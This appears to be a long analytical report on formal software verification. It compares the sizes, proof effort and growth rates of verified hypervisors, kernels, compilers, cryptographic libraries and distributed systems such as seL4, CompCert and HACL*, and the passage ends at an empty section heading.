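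The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created, how much memory they get and when they run. But it no longer has the privileges for operations that touch a virtual machine's data. It must send requests for those to the engine, which checks each one before carrying it out. SeKVM divides the work the same way, but Amazon wrote its verified core from the start in a restricted form of Rust that suits proofs. The core is also small enough for people to audit by hand.

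Even simple operations need long specifications. For example, a virtual processor that calls the engine to switch itself on must already be on, so the engine should return an error code and change nothing else. The formal version of this rule is much longer than that sentence, because it has to describe the state of the whole system and account for earlier error checks.

For every operation it covers, the functional proof shows that the code meets its specification, always finishes, and never causes a memory or runtime error. Confidentiality requires a separate proof that if two systems look identical to an observer but contain different private data, they still look identical after each performs the same step. The observer then learns nothing from that step. The proof fails if, for example, the step sets a public value to 1 only when a private value is 0, because the two systems can then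 look different.

The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan (2025), announcing the work to other researchers in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, described the engine as correct for all operations. But according to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented the project in 2026, the proofs cover the main calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utilities and part of the handling of memory faults and similar events. They had not yet verified the management of PCI devices (hardware such as network cards) or virtual interrupts. The rest of the Nitro Hypervisor is unverified, and the proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon therefore somewhat overstates the result when it describes Nitro as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, although the verified part matters most for isolation.

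Mulligan gave the size as around 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025, and by the following June Amazon Science gave 330,000. The company calls this comparable in size to seL4, which is true of seL4's 2009 proof, but today's is about four times as long. According to AWS's *Isabelle/HOL*, much of the total consists of specifications of the processor, the Rust code and the required properties. None of these announcements gives the number of lines of Rust, so a series based on lines of code cannot yet include the verified kernel or hypervisor code with perhaps the widest commercial reach.

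The Nitro Isolation Engine has been available since June 2026 and is always on for customers on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. At the time, Saidi wrote in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that Amazon planned to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

In the table, the specification column counts only the top level where a proof has several. A dash marks a missing count.

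| System | Verified code (lines) | Specification (lines) | Proof (lines) | Tool | Property proved | Main gaps | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIT, late 1980s | a few hundred machine instructions | — | — | Boyer–Moore prover | isolation of tasks | real hardware, shared memory | none |
| Verisoft, 2000s | — | — | 245,000 steps for the whole stack | mainly Isabelle | correctness from hardware to applications | commercial hardware | research |
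| Hyper-V, 2009 | about 20,000 of 100,000 | annotations in the code | left to the solver | VCC | contracts of separate functions | behaviour of the whole | commercial product |
| PikeOS, 2012 | several thousand, with annotations | annotations in the code | left to the solver | VCC | functional correctness of selected parts | remaining parts, multicore | commercial product, including aircraft |
| seL4, 2009 | 7,500 of 8,700 | 4,900 | 165,000; 200,000 with libraries | Isabelle | functional correctness | boot code, assembly, compiler, multicore | began as research |
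| CertiKOS, 2016 | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | Rocq | functional correctness on several cores | confidentiality between virtual machines | research |
| SeKVM, 2021 | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | Rocq | functional correctness of the core; confidentiality and integrity | availability, compiler, side channels | research |
| Atmosphere, 2025 | 6,000 | — | — | Verus | functional correctness | — | research |
| seL4, 2026 | about 10,000 | — | 1.3 million | Isabelle and automatic solvers | functional correctness, machine code, security | multicore, timing leaks, hardware | cars, aircraft, defence |
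| Nitro Isolation Engine, 2026 | — | included under proof | 330,000 with specification and models | Isabelle | functional correctness, confidentiality, integrity | PCI devices, virtual interrupts, compiler | AWS Graviton5 servers |

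## The largest verified compilers, cryptographic libraries and distributed systems

seL4's first proof relied on GCC, an unverified compiler, to translate the kernel's C code correctly. By 2009 Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, had verified a C compiler of their own. Other teams went on to verify cryptographic libraries and distributed systems. As far as the published counts allow an estimate, no single program in these fields has more than two or three times as much fully verified code as seL4. The larger totals come from adding up many small programs.

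### CompCert

CompCert, the Inria compiler, translates C into assembly. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives its main theorem, which covers every source program S:

```
if    the compiler accepts S and produces C
and   S never performs an undefined operation
then  C behaves in a way that S allows
```

"Behaves" refers to whether the program stops and what input and output it performs, so the theorem does not cover speed. The theorem also allows the compiler to reject programs, so a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, as Leroy points out.

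The last line needs the word "allows" because C leaves some choices to the compiler. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) give an example in *CompCert* of a program that computes f() + g(), where f prints "f" and g prints "g". The C standard lets either function run first, so the program may print "fg" or "gf". CompCert always calls g first, so its compiled code prints "gf". C does not define what happens if a program writes past the end of an array, and the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

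The 2009 compiler worked in 14 passes, with eight intermediate languages between C and the assembly language of the PowerPC processor. The team proved each pass separately. If every pass preserves the program's behaviour, so does the whole chain. The specification and proof of each pass took between 1,500 and 3,000 lines, so the team could roughly predict how much work another pass would take. seL4 is harder to extend, because a new operation has to preserve invariants that the whole kernel depends on.

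For one difficult step, Leroy did not verify the algorithm at all. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, so the compiler must decide which variables can share one. Take this fragment:

```
a = 5
b = 7
c = a + b
```

The third line needs both a and b, so they must be in different registers. If they shared one, the 7 would overwrite the 5, and c would be 14 instead of 12. But c can reuse a's register if nothing needs a afterwards. Finding a good assignment for a large program is hard, but it is easy to check that no two variables needed at the same time share a register. In CompCert, an unverified program proposes the assignment and a small verified checker accepts or rejects it. A bug in the unverified program can stop the compilation, but it can't produce wrong code. SeKVM similarly uses verified code to protect data from an unverified Linux.

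In 2009, Leroy counted 42,000 lines of Rocq in CompCert, excluding comments and blank lines. The compiler itself made up 14% of them (about 5,900 lines), definitions of the languages involved made up 10%, and the correctness proof made up 76%. The proof category includes more than proof steps. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), which covers the later stages of the compiler, gives a finer breakdown of 37,000 lines. Proof scripts are 44%, theorem statements and supporting definitions are 21%, and directives and custom proof tactics are 8%. Proof steps are therefore only about 60% of what the broader count would call proof.

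*Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives CompCert's total as 50,000 lines, and by 2016 it had reached 100,000. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) lists 135,000, which may include code in other languages. Some of the added code replaced unverified components. According to the project's release history, the proof began to cover floating-point arithmetic in 2012, the parser in 2014 and the type checker in 2015. None of the later totals separates the compiler from its proof. If the compiler's share stayed at 14%, the compiler had about 14,000 lines in 2016 and 19,000 in the latest count, but nobody has published the figures that would confirm this.

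### What random testing found in CompCert

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of CompCert and ten other compilers. The team's tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

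At first that included CompCert. It mistranslated this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

"1 && x" is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should always return 1. When compiled with CompCert, it returned 0. This bug and five others like it were in the front end, the part that reads the C code, which the proof did not yet cover. Two more bugs came from a gap in the specification. CompCert produced instructions containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because its model of the PowerPC processor did not limit the number's size. The assembler rejected those instructions, so no wrong program resulted.

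CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then spent about six processor-years testing the development version of early 2011 and found no case where it produced wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested with that result. They also found bugs in every other compiler's middle stages, which do most of the optimising, but none in CompCert's. Huang and colleagues report that another testing tool, Orion, found 147 bugs in GCC and LLVM but none in CompCert.

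This is some of the best evidence that a proof prevents bugs in practice, because Csmith tested the verified and unverified compilers in the same way. But Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, recursion or function pointers, so the result doesn't extend to those features. CompCert also performs fewer optimisations than GCC, which leaves less room for bugs. In 2016 the code it generated ran about 10% to 20% slower than GCC's optimised code on PowerPC and ARM processors.

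CompCert's adoption took much longer than its first proof. The compiler had its first public release in 2008 and has been on sale since 2015. In March 2026 it was qualified for a computer on ATR 42/72 passenger aircraft. The project reports that this was the first time a developer of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for its choice of compiler.

### CakeML

CompCert's proof is about a compiler written in Rocq. To run it, the developers translate it into OCaml and compile the result with the OCaml compiler, and they have to trust both steps. CakeML, a project that began in 2012, removes the need to trust these steps. It compiles a functional language based on Standard ML, and it can compile itself.

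The CakeML developers defined their compiler as a function inside the proof assistant HOL4, then ran it there on its own source code. This produced machine code and a theorem that the machine code implements the compiler. Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019) report in *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* that translation took about 9 hours and evaluation another 24 to 30. The compiler's guarantee also covers the code that manages memory while a compiled program runs. A compiled program may stop early if it runs out of memory, but otherwise it must behave as its source code prescribes.

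The whole CakeML development has about 100,000 lines, according to both the 2019 paper and *A New Verified Compiler Backend for CakeML* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2016), so the two papers don't show whether it grew in between. Neither paper counts the compiler separately, so its size can't be compared with seL4's 7,500 lines. According to Huang and colleagues, people use CakeML mostly in research.

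Tan and colleagues also warn against extrapolating from such projects to ordinary software. They think that verifying a compiler not designed for verification is possible in theory, but expect the work to be prohibitive in practice. Linux and GCC, obvious targets for a forecast, were not designed to be verified, unlike CakeML, CompCert and seL4.

### Cryptographic libraries

Verified code has spread faster in cryptography than in any other field. Cryptographic routines are short and rarely change, and standards define most of them in exact mathematics. A browser's developers can also replace one routine with a verified version without changing the rest of the browser.

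Many of these routines calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number p. Curve25519, for instance, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, uses p = 2^255 − 19. The specification of multiplication fits on one line: the result must have the same remainder as a × b. The code is more complicated, because the numbers are too long for a register and ordinary division is slow. If p has the form 2^k − c, the program can avoid the division by splitting the product into a high part h and a low part l:

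```
a × b  =  2^k × h + l
       =  (2^k − c) × h + c × h + l
       =  p × h + (c × h + l)
```

Since p × h is a multiple of p, the program can drop it and keep the much smaller number c × h + l. With k = 6 and c = 3, p is 61. To multiply 50 by 40, the program writes the product, 2,000, as 64 × 31 + 16 and replaces it with 3 × 31 + 16, which is 109. Repeating the step turns 109, or 64 × 1 + 45, into 48, which is the remainder when 2,000 is divided by 61.

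The derivation holds for every k and c, so one proof covers a whole family of primes. Fiat-Crypto, a project from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses this to generate specialised C code for whichever prime a user needs, starting from general templates proved in Rocq. In a 2019 paper, its developers reported fast code for 80 primes. Google adopted some of the generated code in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library used by Chrome and Android. Each further prime adds verified lines of C with almost no new proof, so the number of verified lines can rise steeply even if nobody has become better at proving large programs.

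HACL*, a cryptographic library from Inria and Microsoft Research, uses the solver-based verifier F*. Its developers write the code and its annotations in F*, and a tool translates the code into C. They prove functional correctness, memory safety, and that secret values never determine which branch the program takes or which memory address it reads, which prevents some timing attacks. The library's 2017 paper reports about 800 lines of specification, 23,000 lines of F* code and proof, and 7,200 lines of generated C. Huang and colleagues list the size of HACL* as 31,000 lines, the sum of these counts, so their figure seems to include the same routines twice, once in F* and once in C. Firefox began using HACL* code in 2017, and the Linux kernel later adopted some too. EverCrypt, a 2020 project, combined HACL* with verified assembly code and selects the fastest version that the user's processor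 supports.

Amazon's s2n-bignum is a collection of arithmetic routines written in assembly for Arm and Intel-type processors. Its developers use the proof assistant HOL Light to prove that the machine code is functionally correct, so users don't have to trust a compiler. A related library, mlkem-native, implements ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that should resist attacks by quantum computers. Its developers use an automatic tool, CBMC, to show that its C code is memory-safe, and HOL Light to prove that core assembly routines are functionally correct. Because these are different properties, the C code and the assembly routines belong on different growth curves. Amazon's cryptographic library, AWS-LC, includes code from both projects, and Microsoft has started verifying parts of its library SymCrypt.

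All of these libraries are collections of small programs. In 2017, HACL* had 7,200 lines of C, close to seL4's total, but that code covered about a dozen algorithms, so each proof dealt with far less code than seL4's.

### Distributed and cloud systems

A distributed system runs on several machines that exchange messages. Suppose three servers each keep a copy of a counter, so that the service survives if one fails. A client sends a request to add 1, the reply gets lost, and the client sends the request again. A faulty system might add 1 twice, or one server might report 6 while another still reports 5. The specification can be short, since clients should see what a single reliable counter would show, but the proof is long because it must account for a network that may delay, repeat, reorder or lose any message.

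Microsoft Research's IronFleet, from 2015, verified two distributed systems in Dafny. One replicates a service across several machines, and the other is a database that divides its data among several machines. The team proved that the servers' code follows a protocol and that the protocol meets the specification, much as seL4's proof goes through an intermediate level. They also proved that the systems eventually answer requests if the network eventually delivers messages. Together they had about 5,000 lines of executable code and 39,000 lines of proof.

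A 2017 study by Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in IronFleet and two other verified distributed systems. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about what surrounded the verified code, such as the file system and the network, and none was in the protocols. Huang and colleagues note that earlier surveys reached a similar conclusion, that verification prevents protocol bugs but someone still has to test the assumptions. Similarly, CompCert's bugs were in the unverified front end and the processor model.

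Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, shows how a product can benefit from proofs that do not cover its code. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action, such as Alice viewing a photo album. The developers wrote a model of the authorization engine, first in Dafny and later in Lean, and proved properties of it, including that a request fails if any applicable rule forbids it, even if others permit it. But Amazon's customers run a separate engine written in Rust. The developers compare the two on millions of random inputs, which is good testing but leaves the Rust code unverified. A series that counts only code covered by a theorem would therefore exclude Cedar's production engine.

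Amazon has another authorization engine, which handles requests to its cloud services. Its engineers wrote it in Dafny, proved it correct, and translated it into the Java code that Amazon has run since 2024. Donaldson notes that this engine's unstable proofs delayed deployments.

### How much verified code had reached users

Between December 2020 and October 2021, Huang and colleagues searched for verified systems in use. Their main table lists 32 systems and gives sizes for 28. The median is about 28,000 lines and the sum is about 2.6 million, but the sum greatly overstates the amount of verified code. The web browser Quark accounts for 976,000 lines, nearly all in an ordinary browser engine that a small verified core restricts. CompCert and CakeML add 235,000 lines that are mostly proof. The table lists Hyper-V at 105,000 lines, of which its team verified about a fifth. It lists Ironclad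 at 85,000 lines, twice Heiser's total for its code, specification and proof.

Without Quark, 1.6 million lines remain, and more than half of them come from four industrial systems: software for Lockheed's C-130J military aircraft (350,000 lines), the British air traffic control system iFACTS (250,000), an airport shuttle at Roissy near Paris (158,000) and the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station (150,000). All four are many times larger than seL4, but they don't extend its curve. The survey lists only "security" for the shuttle. For iFACTS it lists functional correctness, but only after the absence of run-time errors, and the system has only 0.3 lines of specification per line of code, so the property proved throughout iFACTS is probably narrower than seL4's. On a separate curve for the absence of run-time errors, the record was probably already around a quarter of a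 million lines before AI systems wrote any of the proofs.

The survey's definition of "deployed" is also generous, since it includes anything people can download. Size is a poor guide to how widely software is used. The smallest entry, at 700 lines, is the verified part of s2n, Amazon's software for encrypted connections. It is a separate project from s2n-bignum and handles traffic for one of the world's largest cloud providers.

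The table below marks sums of several programs or routines. A dash again marks a missing count.

| System | Verified code (lines) | Specification (lines) | Proof (lines) | Tool | Property proved | Main gaps | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2009 | 5,900 | 4,200 | 32,000 | Rocq | compiled code behaves as the source allows | parser, assembler, linker | began as research |
| CompCert, 2016 | — | included under proof | 100,000 with code and specification | Rocq | same, for more of C and more processors | preprocessor, assembler, linker | commercial; aircraft |
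| CakeML, 2019 | — | included under proof | 100,000 with code and specification | HOL4 | machine code behaves as the source, unless memory runs out | outside code that programs call | mostly research |
| HACL*, 2017 (sum) | 7,200 of generated C | 800 | 23,000 with F* code | F* | functional correctness, memory safety, no secret-dependent branches or addresses | translation to C, C compiler | Firefox, Linux |
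| Fiat-Crypto, 2019 (sum) | — (generated for 80 primes) | — | — | Rocq | functional correctness of arithmetic | C compiler, surrounding code | Chrome, Android |
| EverCrypt, 2020 (sum) | — | — | — | F* and Vale, a tool for assembly | as for HACL*, including assembly | translation to C, C compiler | parts in other software |
| s2n-bignum, 2020s (sum) | — | — | — | HOL Light | functional correctness of machine code | processor model | Amazon's AWS-LC |
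| mlkem-native, 2025 (sum) | — | — | — | CBMC, HOL Light | memory safety of C; functional correctness of core assembly | functional correctness of C | Amazon's AWS-LC |
| IronFleet, 2015 (sum of two) | 5,000 | — | 39,000 | Dafny | functional correctness, eventual replies | compiler, operating system, network assumptions | research |
| Cedar, 2024 | none in the production engine | — | — | Lean, earlier Dafny | properties of a model | production code, which is only tested against the model | Amazon cloud services |

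## The growth rate that the hand-proved record supports

Estimates of the doubling time for fully verified programs range from about five years to more than forty, depending on which entries the series includes. The range is wide because few of the systems in the two preceding tables have a usable count of verified code, and even fewer ever held the record for size.

The usual model of such growth is exponential:

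```
S(t) = S0 × 2^((t − t0) / D)
```

S0 is the size at a starting date t0, and D is the doubling time. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the curve into a straight line:

```
log2 S(t) = log2 S0 + (t − t0) / D
```

The line rises by 1 every D years, so its slope is 1/D. With two points, D is the number of years between them divided by the number of doublings. For instance, seL4's proof grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to 1.3 million in 2026. That is a factor of 6.5, or 2.7 doublings, in 17 years, so D is 6.3 years. With more points, the standard method is least squares, which finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. D is still 1 divided by the slope.

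### The largest fully verified program

This series could have four entries. KIT had a few hundred machine instructions in the late 1980s, taken here as 300 in 1989. seL4 had 7,500 verified lines in 2009. CompCert had about 14,000 in 2016. If the compiler's share of the project stayed at 14%, it had about 19,000 around 2021.

| Entries used | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All four | 5.2 years |
| Without KIT | 8.9 years |
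| seL4 alone, 7,500 lines in 2009 and 10,000 in 2026 | 41 years |
| seL4 in 2009, then iFACTS at 250,000 lines in 2021 | 2.4 years |
| Hyper-V at 20,000 lines in 2009, then CompCert in 2021 | no growth |

KIT's size is measured in machine instructions, which is a good reason to drop it, but doing so raises the doubling time by 70%. Dropping CompCert as well, because nobody has published the size of the later compiler, leaves only seL4. Its doubling time of 41 years is also imprecise, because Heiser gives the kernel's present size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines, and the 2009 count can include or exclude the unverified C code. Depending on which sizes are used, the doubling time ranges from 25 to 85 years.

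The last two rows of the table include projects that verified weaker properties. These were probably little more than the absence of run-time errors for iFACTS, and the contracts of separate functions for Hyper-V. Including such a project at the end of the series makes growth look very fast, while including one at the start removes the growth altogether.

The most defensible doubling time is about nine years, because that figure is based only on functional correctness and source code. However, two of its three data points are estimates, and the data end in 2021. If no hand-proved program has exceeded CompCert in size since then, the doubling time for 2009 to 2026 is closer to 13 years.

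The sizes in the record reflect what people chose to build as well as what they could prove, so a flat record also doesn't show that nobody could have verified a larger program. seL4's designers wanted a small kernel, and Heiser calls the rapid growth of verification effort with specification size "a strong incentive to keep things small and simple". CompCert grew partly because its developers added support for more processors and more of the C language.

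### Cryptographic collections

The cryptographic series has only one usable point, the 7,200 lines of C in HACL* in 2017, so it can't give a doubling time. The 31,000 lines in Huang and colleagues' survey seem to include specification and proof, so the two figures are probably not comparable. Comparing them would suggest a doubling every two years between 2017 and 2021, but all of that growth would come from a change in counting.

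Verified cryptography did expand in those years. Project Everest (2025), a retrospective by a team that Microsoft Research started in 2016, describes nearly nine years of work on verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections. But even complete line counts would measure that expansion poorly, because tools such as Fiat-Crypto generate verified C on demand.

### Lines of proof

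seL4's proof has the longest run of published counts: 200,000 lines in 2009, 500,000 in 2015, just over 600,000 in 2017, a million in 2019 and 1.3 million in 2026. A least-squares fit gives a doubling time of 6.2 years. Without the last point, it is 4.5 years. From 2019 to 2026 alone it is more than 18 years, and Andronick (2022), in *The seL4 Verification Journey*, still put the total at "more than a million lines" three years after it had reached that mark.

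Such a fit is very sensitive to which line count is used. Heiser's blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the seL4 proof at a quarter of a million lines, half the figure Trustworthy Systems had given a year earlier for all related proof files. The lower figure probably covers fewer files. Using it as the second point would raise the doubling time for the early years from 4.5 years to 22.

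The growth also came in bursts. The slides for *Proof Engineering* (Klein, Matichuk and colleagues, 2015) chart the proof from 2004 to 2012, and its steep climbs coincide with particular tasks, such as the refinement proof between the abstract and executable specifications. Klein and colleagues suggest a possible law that proofs always become larger and more complex over time, by analogy with Cope's rule in biology, which holds that animal lineages tend to evolve larger bodies. They leave open whether the law is true.

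Even a steady growth rate would be little evidence of how large a program people can verify, because much of the added proof covers more properties and processors rather than more code. As Andronick puts it, "there is no such thing as 'the seL4 proof'", only a number of proofs about a number of versions of the kernel.

### The distance to a million lines

Going from seL4's 8,700 lines in 2009 to a million takes log₂(1,000,000 / 8,700), or about 6.8 doublings. Going to 40 million lines, roughly the size of Linux, takes about 12.2. Starting from the 7,500 lines that the proof covered adds only 0.2 to each. Counting forward from 2009 gives these dates:

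| Doubling time | A million lines | 40 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 years (weaker property admitted) | 2025 | 2038 |
| 5.2 years | 2045 | 2072 |
| 8.9 years | 2070 | 2117 |
| 41 years | 2290 | 2508 |

The doubling time is less certain than the program sizes, and an error in it changes the forecast much more. Miscounting the starting program's size by a factor of two shifts the forecast by one doubling time, while the same error in the doubling time doubles or halves the whole wait.

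The dates in the bottom row show that seL4's growth gives no reason to expect a million-line proof of functional correctness within any useful planning period. They have no value as predictions, since nobody can expect a trend in programming to last for centuries.

### The field's own forecast of a million lines

Researchers in the field set their own size target in 2003, when Tony Hoare's *The Verifying Compiler* proposed an international project to build a compiler that checks a program's correctness before running it. Hoare hoped to see it tested on "millions of lines of open source software". The compiler would establish structural integrity, security and similar properties for most of that code, and only critical parts would receive more substantial verification. A project on this scale might take a thousand person-years over ten years or more.

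Hoare and Misra made the target more precise in *Verified software* (2005). They wanted a public repository of over a million lines, in hundreds of programs and modules of 1,000 to 100,000 lines each. They estimated that the work would need more than 1,000 person-years and take fifteen years, "starting perhaps in five years' time". In *The Ideal of Verified Software* (2006), Hoare repeated the figure more loosely as "(say)" a million lines of useful code. The plan became the Verified Software Initiative. Its manifesto, *The Verified Software Initiative* (Hoare, Misra and colleagues, 2007), also allowed fifteen years.

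The deadline therefore depends on which document is used. The manifesto's fifteen years ended in 2022, while Hoare and Misra had promised results within twenty years, by 2025. In *The First Fifteen Years of the Verified Software Project* (2021), Müller and Shankar date the project from about 2006.

The definition of a verified line matters more. Hoare and Misra counted executable lines in programs that a verifier had mechanically checked against a full or partial specification. A line would count at any level in a hierarchy that ran from the absence of specific errors such as buffer overflows, through crash-proofing, security and safety, up to total functional correctness. The project would then try to raise the line's level. They also proposed to track the length of the largest verified module separately from the total.

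On the loosest reading, the field came close to the target or passed it. The four large industrial systems in Huang and colleagues' survey, which ended in 2021, total 908,000 lines, and the smaller systems would probably bring the total above a million. But the initiative contributed little to this. *The Verified Software Initiative* (Shankar, 2007) already listed verified code for the Paris metro and several British industrial projects among the field's landmarks. The protection system at Sizewell B belongs to a reactor that began generating electricity in 1995.

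By the strictest reading, the field fell far short of the target of a million lines. seL4, CompCert, HACL*, Ironclad, CertiKOS, IronFleet and SeKVM together had about 58,000 lines of functionally correct code, or 6% of the target, even with the generous estimate for CompCert. CakeML, EverCrypt and some other systems have no separate code count, but they would have to contain more than 900,000 lines together to make up the difference.

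Shankar's milestones are a better test because they name the software. The milestones for years 6 to 10 were medium-sized examples such as the operating system MINIX 3 and libraries such as OpenSSL. The milestone for years 11 to 15 was a LAMP stack, which runs many websites and combines Linux, the Apache web server, the MySQL database and the PHP language. Nobody had verified such a stack by 2022. Shankar also said the initiative would be a success "when verified software begins to drive out its unverified counterpart". That has begun in cryptography, where browsers and operating systems have replaced some routines with verified ones.

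In *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)*, Andronick (2019) judged that Hoare's dream of verified software as the industrial norm, which goes back to a 1969 paper, had "not been fully achieved yet". According to Andronick, Hoare had expected fear of lawsuits over software errors to push companies towards proof. Hoare explained that this didn't happen because companies could always defend themselves by showing that they had followed state-of-the-art practice, which did not include proof.

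Hoare and Misra also planned for too little effort. They set aside a little more than half of the total for verifying the code, or somewhat over 500 person-years for a million lines. At the rate Kleppmann calculates for seL4, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

The organisers had anticipated some of the difficulties. The plan did get under way, and Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues describe the repository and the first pilot projects in a survey of industrial projects. But the main scientific risk identified in the manifesto was that experience with one program might not carry over to the next. The exponential model depends on this carry-over, because growth compounds only if each finished proof makes the next one easier, through better tools, reusable libraries or trained people. If most of the experience stays inside one project, there is little reason to expect a constant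 doubling time.

### Is verification catching up with ordinary software?

A million lines is a fixed target, but the software that people would like to verify keeps growing. Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten (2016), in *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software*, measured that growth across 404 million lines of open and proprietary code. They used the sizes at the two ends of each project's history:

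```
annual growth factor = (S / S0)^(1 / r)
```

Here r is the number of years between the two measurements. The median factor was 1.21, or growth of 21% a year, and the paper reports an average doubling time of about 42 months.

Hatton and colleagues chose this simple measure after plotting 2,118 open-source projects and finding no model that suited them all. Some projects grew in bursts, some shrank, and others oscillated. Growth rates varied widely around the median, with the middle half of the projects growing by 8% to 47% a year, or doubling in anywhere from about nine years to less than two. Larger projects did not grow systematically faster or slower than small ones. The median figure describes software under active development, because the researchers removed projects whose histories did not show continual and generally increasing growth.

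At 42 months per doubling, ordinary software would have grown about elevenfold between 2009 and 2021. The size of the largest fully verified program grew about 2.5-fold, from seL4 to the estimate for CompCert. By this comparison, the ratio of ordinary to verified software size grew about fourfold.

Verification by hand was falling behind Linux, even though Linux's growth had slowed. Linux had 4.9 million lines in 2008, according to data that Hatton and colleagues collected, and has about 40 million now. It therefore doubled about every six years, much more slowly than in the 1990s. In 2008 it was about 650 times as large as the code that the seL4 proof covered a year later. Today it is about 2,100 times CompCert's estimated size and 4,000 times the size of seL4.

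For a growing target, the time to catch up depends on both doubling times:

```
years = log2(T / S) / (1/D − 1/E)
```

T is the present size of the target, S is the present size of the largest verified program, and E is the target's doubling time. With D at 2.4 years and E at 6, closing a gap of 4,000 to 1 would take about 48 years, compared with 29 if the target stopped growing. If D is longer than E, verification never catches up. This is the case for all the estimates of D for functional correctness that are nine years or more.

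Some verification targets need not grow, because a team can freeze the part of a system that enforces its security and let the rest expand, as SeKVM's developers did with Linux. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* described a similar approach for seL4, using the verified kernel to gain assurance about safety and security properties of systems of around a million lines.

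## What a verified line cost in human effort, and how proofs grow with size

Klein proposed verifying only the critical parts of million-line systems because a full proof of that much code looked infeasible. The first proof of seL4 took the team between 11 and 25 person-years, depending on what the count includes, and covered only 7,500 lines of C. There is also evidence that a proof's length grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. If this holds for whole systems, a program with a specification ten times as large as seL4's would need a proof a hundred times as long, unless its designers could divide it into independent parts.

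### What the figures for seL4 include

The highest figure, 25 person-years, covers the whole project. Trustworthy Systems counts the design, documentation and implementation of the kernel as well as its verification. Klein's total includes exploratory work and models that the proof never used. In a later, more detailed account, the team put the total at 22.7 person-years, of which 2.2 went to writing the kernel and 20.5 to the proof. People usually round the proof figure to 20.

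About nine of the 20.5 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, such as a library of facts about fixed-size machine words. The specifications took roughly half a person-year. The two refinement proofs took the remaining 11, eight for the upper one and three for the lower. Heiser complains in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* that authors keep quoting 20 person-years when the verification of seL4 itself took 11.

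The table converts each figure into lines per person-year, counting only the 7,500 lines that the proof covers. Counting all 8,700 lines of C would raise the rates by about a sixth.

| Person-years | What they include | Verified lines per person-year | Dollars per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | the whole project, with exploratory work | 300 | 700 |
| 22.7 | kernel, proof and reusable tools | 330 | 362 |
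| 20.5 | proof and reusable tools | 370 | — |
| 11 to 12 | proof specific to seL4 | 630 to 680 | under 350 |
| 8 to 10 (estimate) | a similar kernel and its proof, by the same team | 750 to 940 | 127 to 230 |

The dollar figures are less reliable than the person-years. Klein's price for the whole project, $700 a line, is nearly twice the later $362, but the effort behind the two figures differs by only a tenth. Most of the difference in price comes from the assumed cost of labour. If both prices are for 8,700 lines, a person-year costs about $244,000 in the first and $139,000 in the second.

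The team used these prices to argue that proof was already affordable for critical software. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper from the defence contractor General Dynamics and NICTA, adds $78 per line for the security proofs to the $362. It compares the total with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Klein had made a similar comparison but called it "not entirely fair", partly because certification involves more than verification. Klein and colleagues estimated that the seL4 approach costs about five times as much as good, uncertified embedded software.

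The estimate of 8 to 10 person-years for a repeat is for the same team with its tools already built. Potts and colleagues likewise expected a similar project to cost about half as much, or $200 per line. Heiser, who co-wrote the white paper, was less optimistic by 2025 and did not expect anyone to verify a system truly like seL4 for significantly less money soon.

Effort and size also have to be measured at the same date. Ringer and colleagues report the 20 person-years spent on the first proof alongside the 480,000 lines of specification and proof that existed in 2014. Those figures give 24,000 lines per person-year, but the first proof had only 200,000 lines, which gives 10,000. The refinement proof alone had 165,000 lines and took 11 person-years, or 15,000 lines per person-year.

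### Effort per line of proof

The rate of 15,000 lines of proof per person-year seems to have been fairly steady within the project. The rate was about 14,000 for the upper refinement proof and 18,000 for the lower one. The later integrity proof had 10,500 lines and took 7.4 person-months, a rate of 17,000.

*Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) studied this relationship more systematically, using size and effort data from the history of nine projects associated with the seL4 proof. Effort in person-weeks rose linearly with lines of proof script, both for projects and for individuals.

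Klein and colleagues give more detail on the data, which came from six parts of the seL4 proof and three large specifications. R² was 0.914. (R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.) A second comparison used 24 contributions by individual people and counted every line they had changed, including lines that are not in the final version. Its R² was 0.93, but the effort per line was quite different.

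This is good evidence that lines of proof measure effort within one team using one proof assistant, but weak evidence that they do so across teams. The computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres, has about 510,000 lines and took an estimated 20 person-years, or about 25,500 lines per person-year. A team also can't use the linear relationship to budget a project at the start, because nobody knows yet how long the proof will be.

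### The median for other projects

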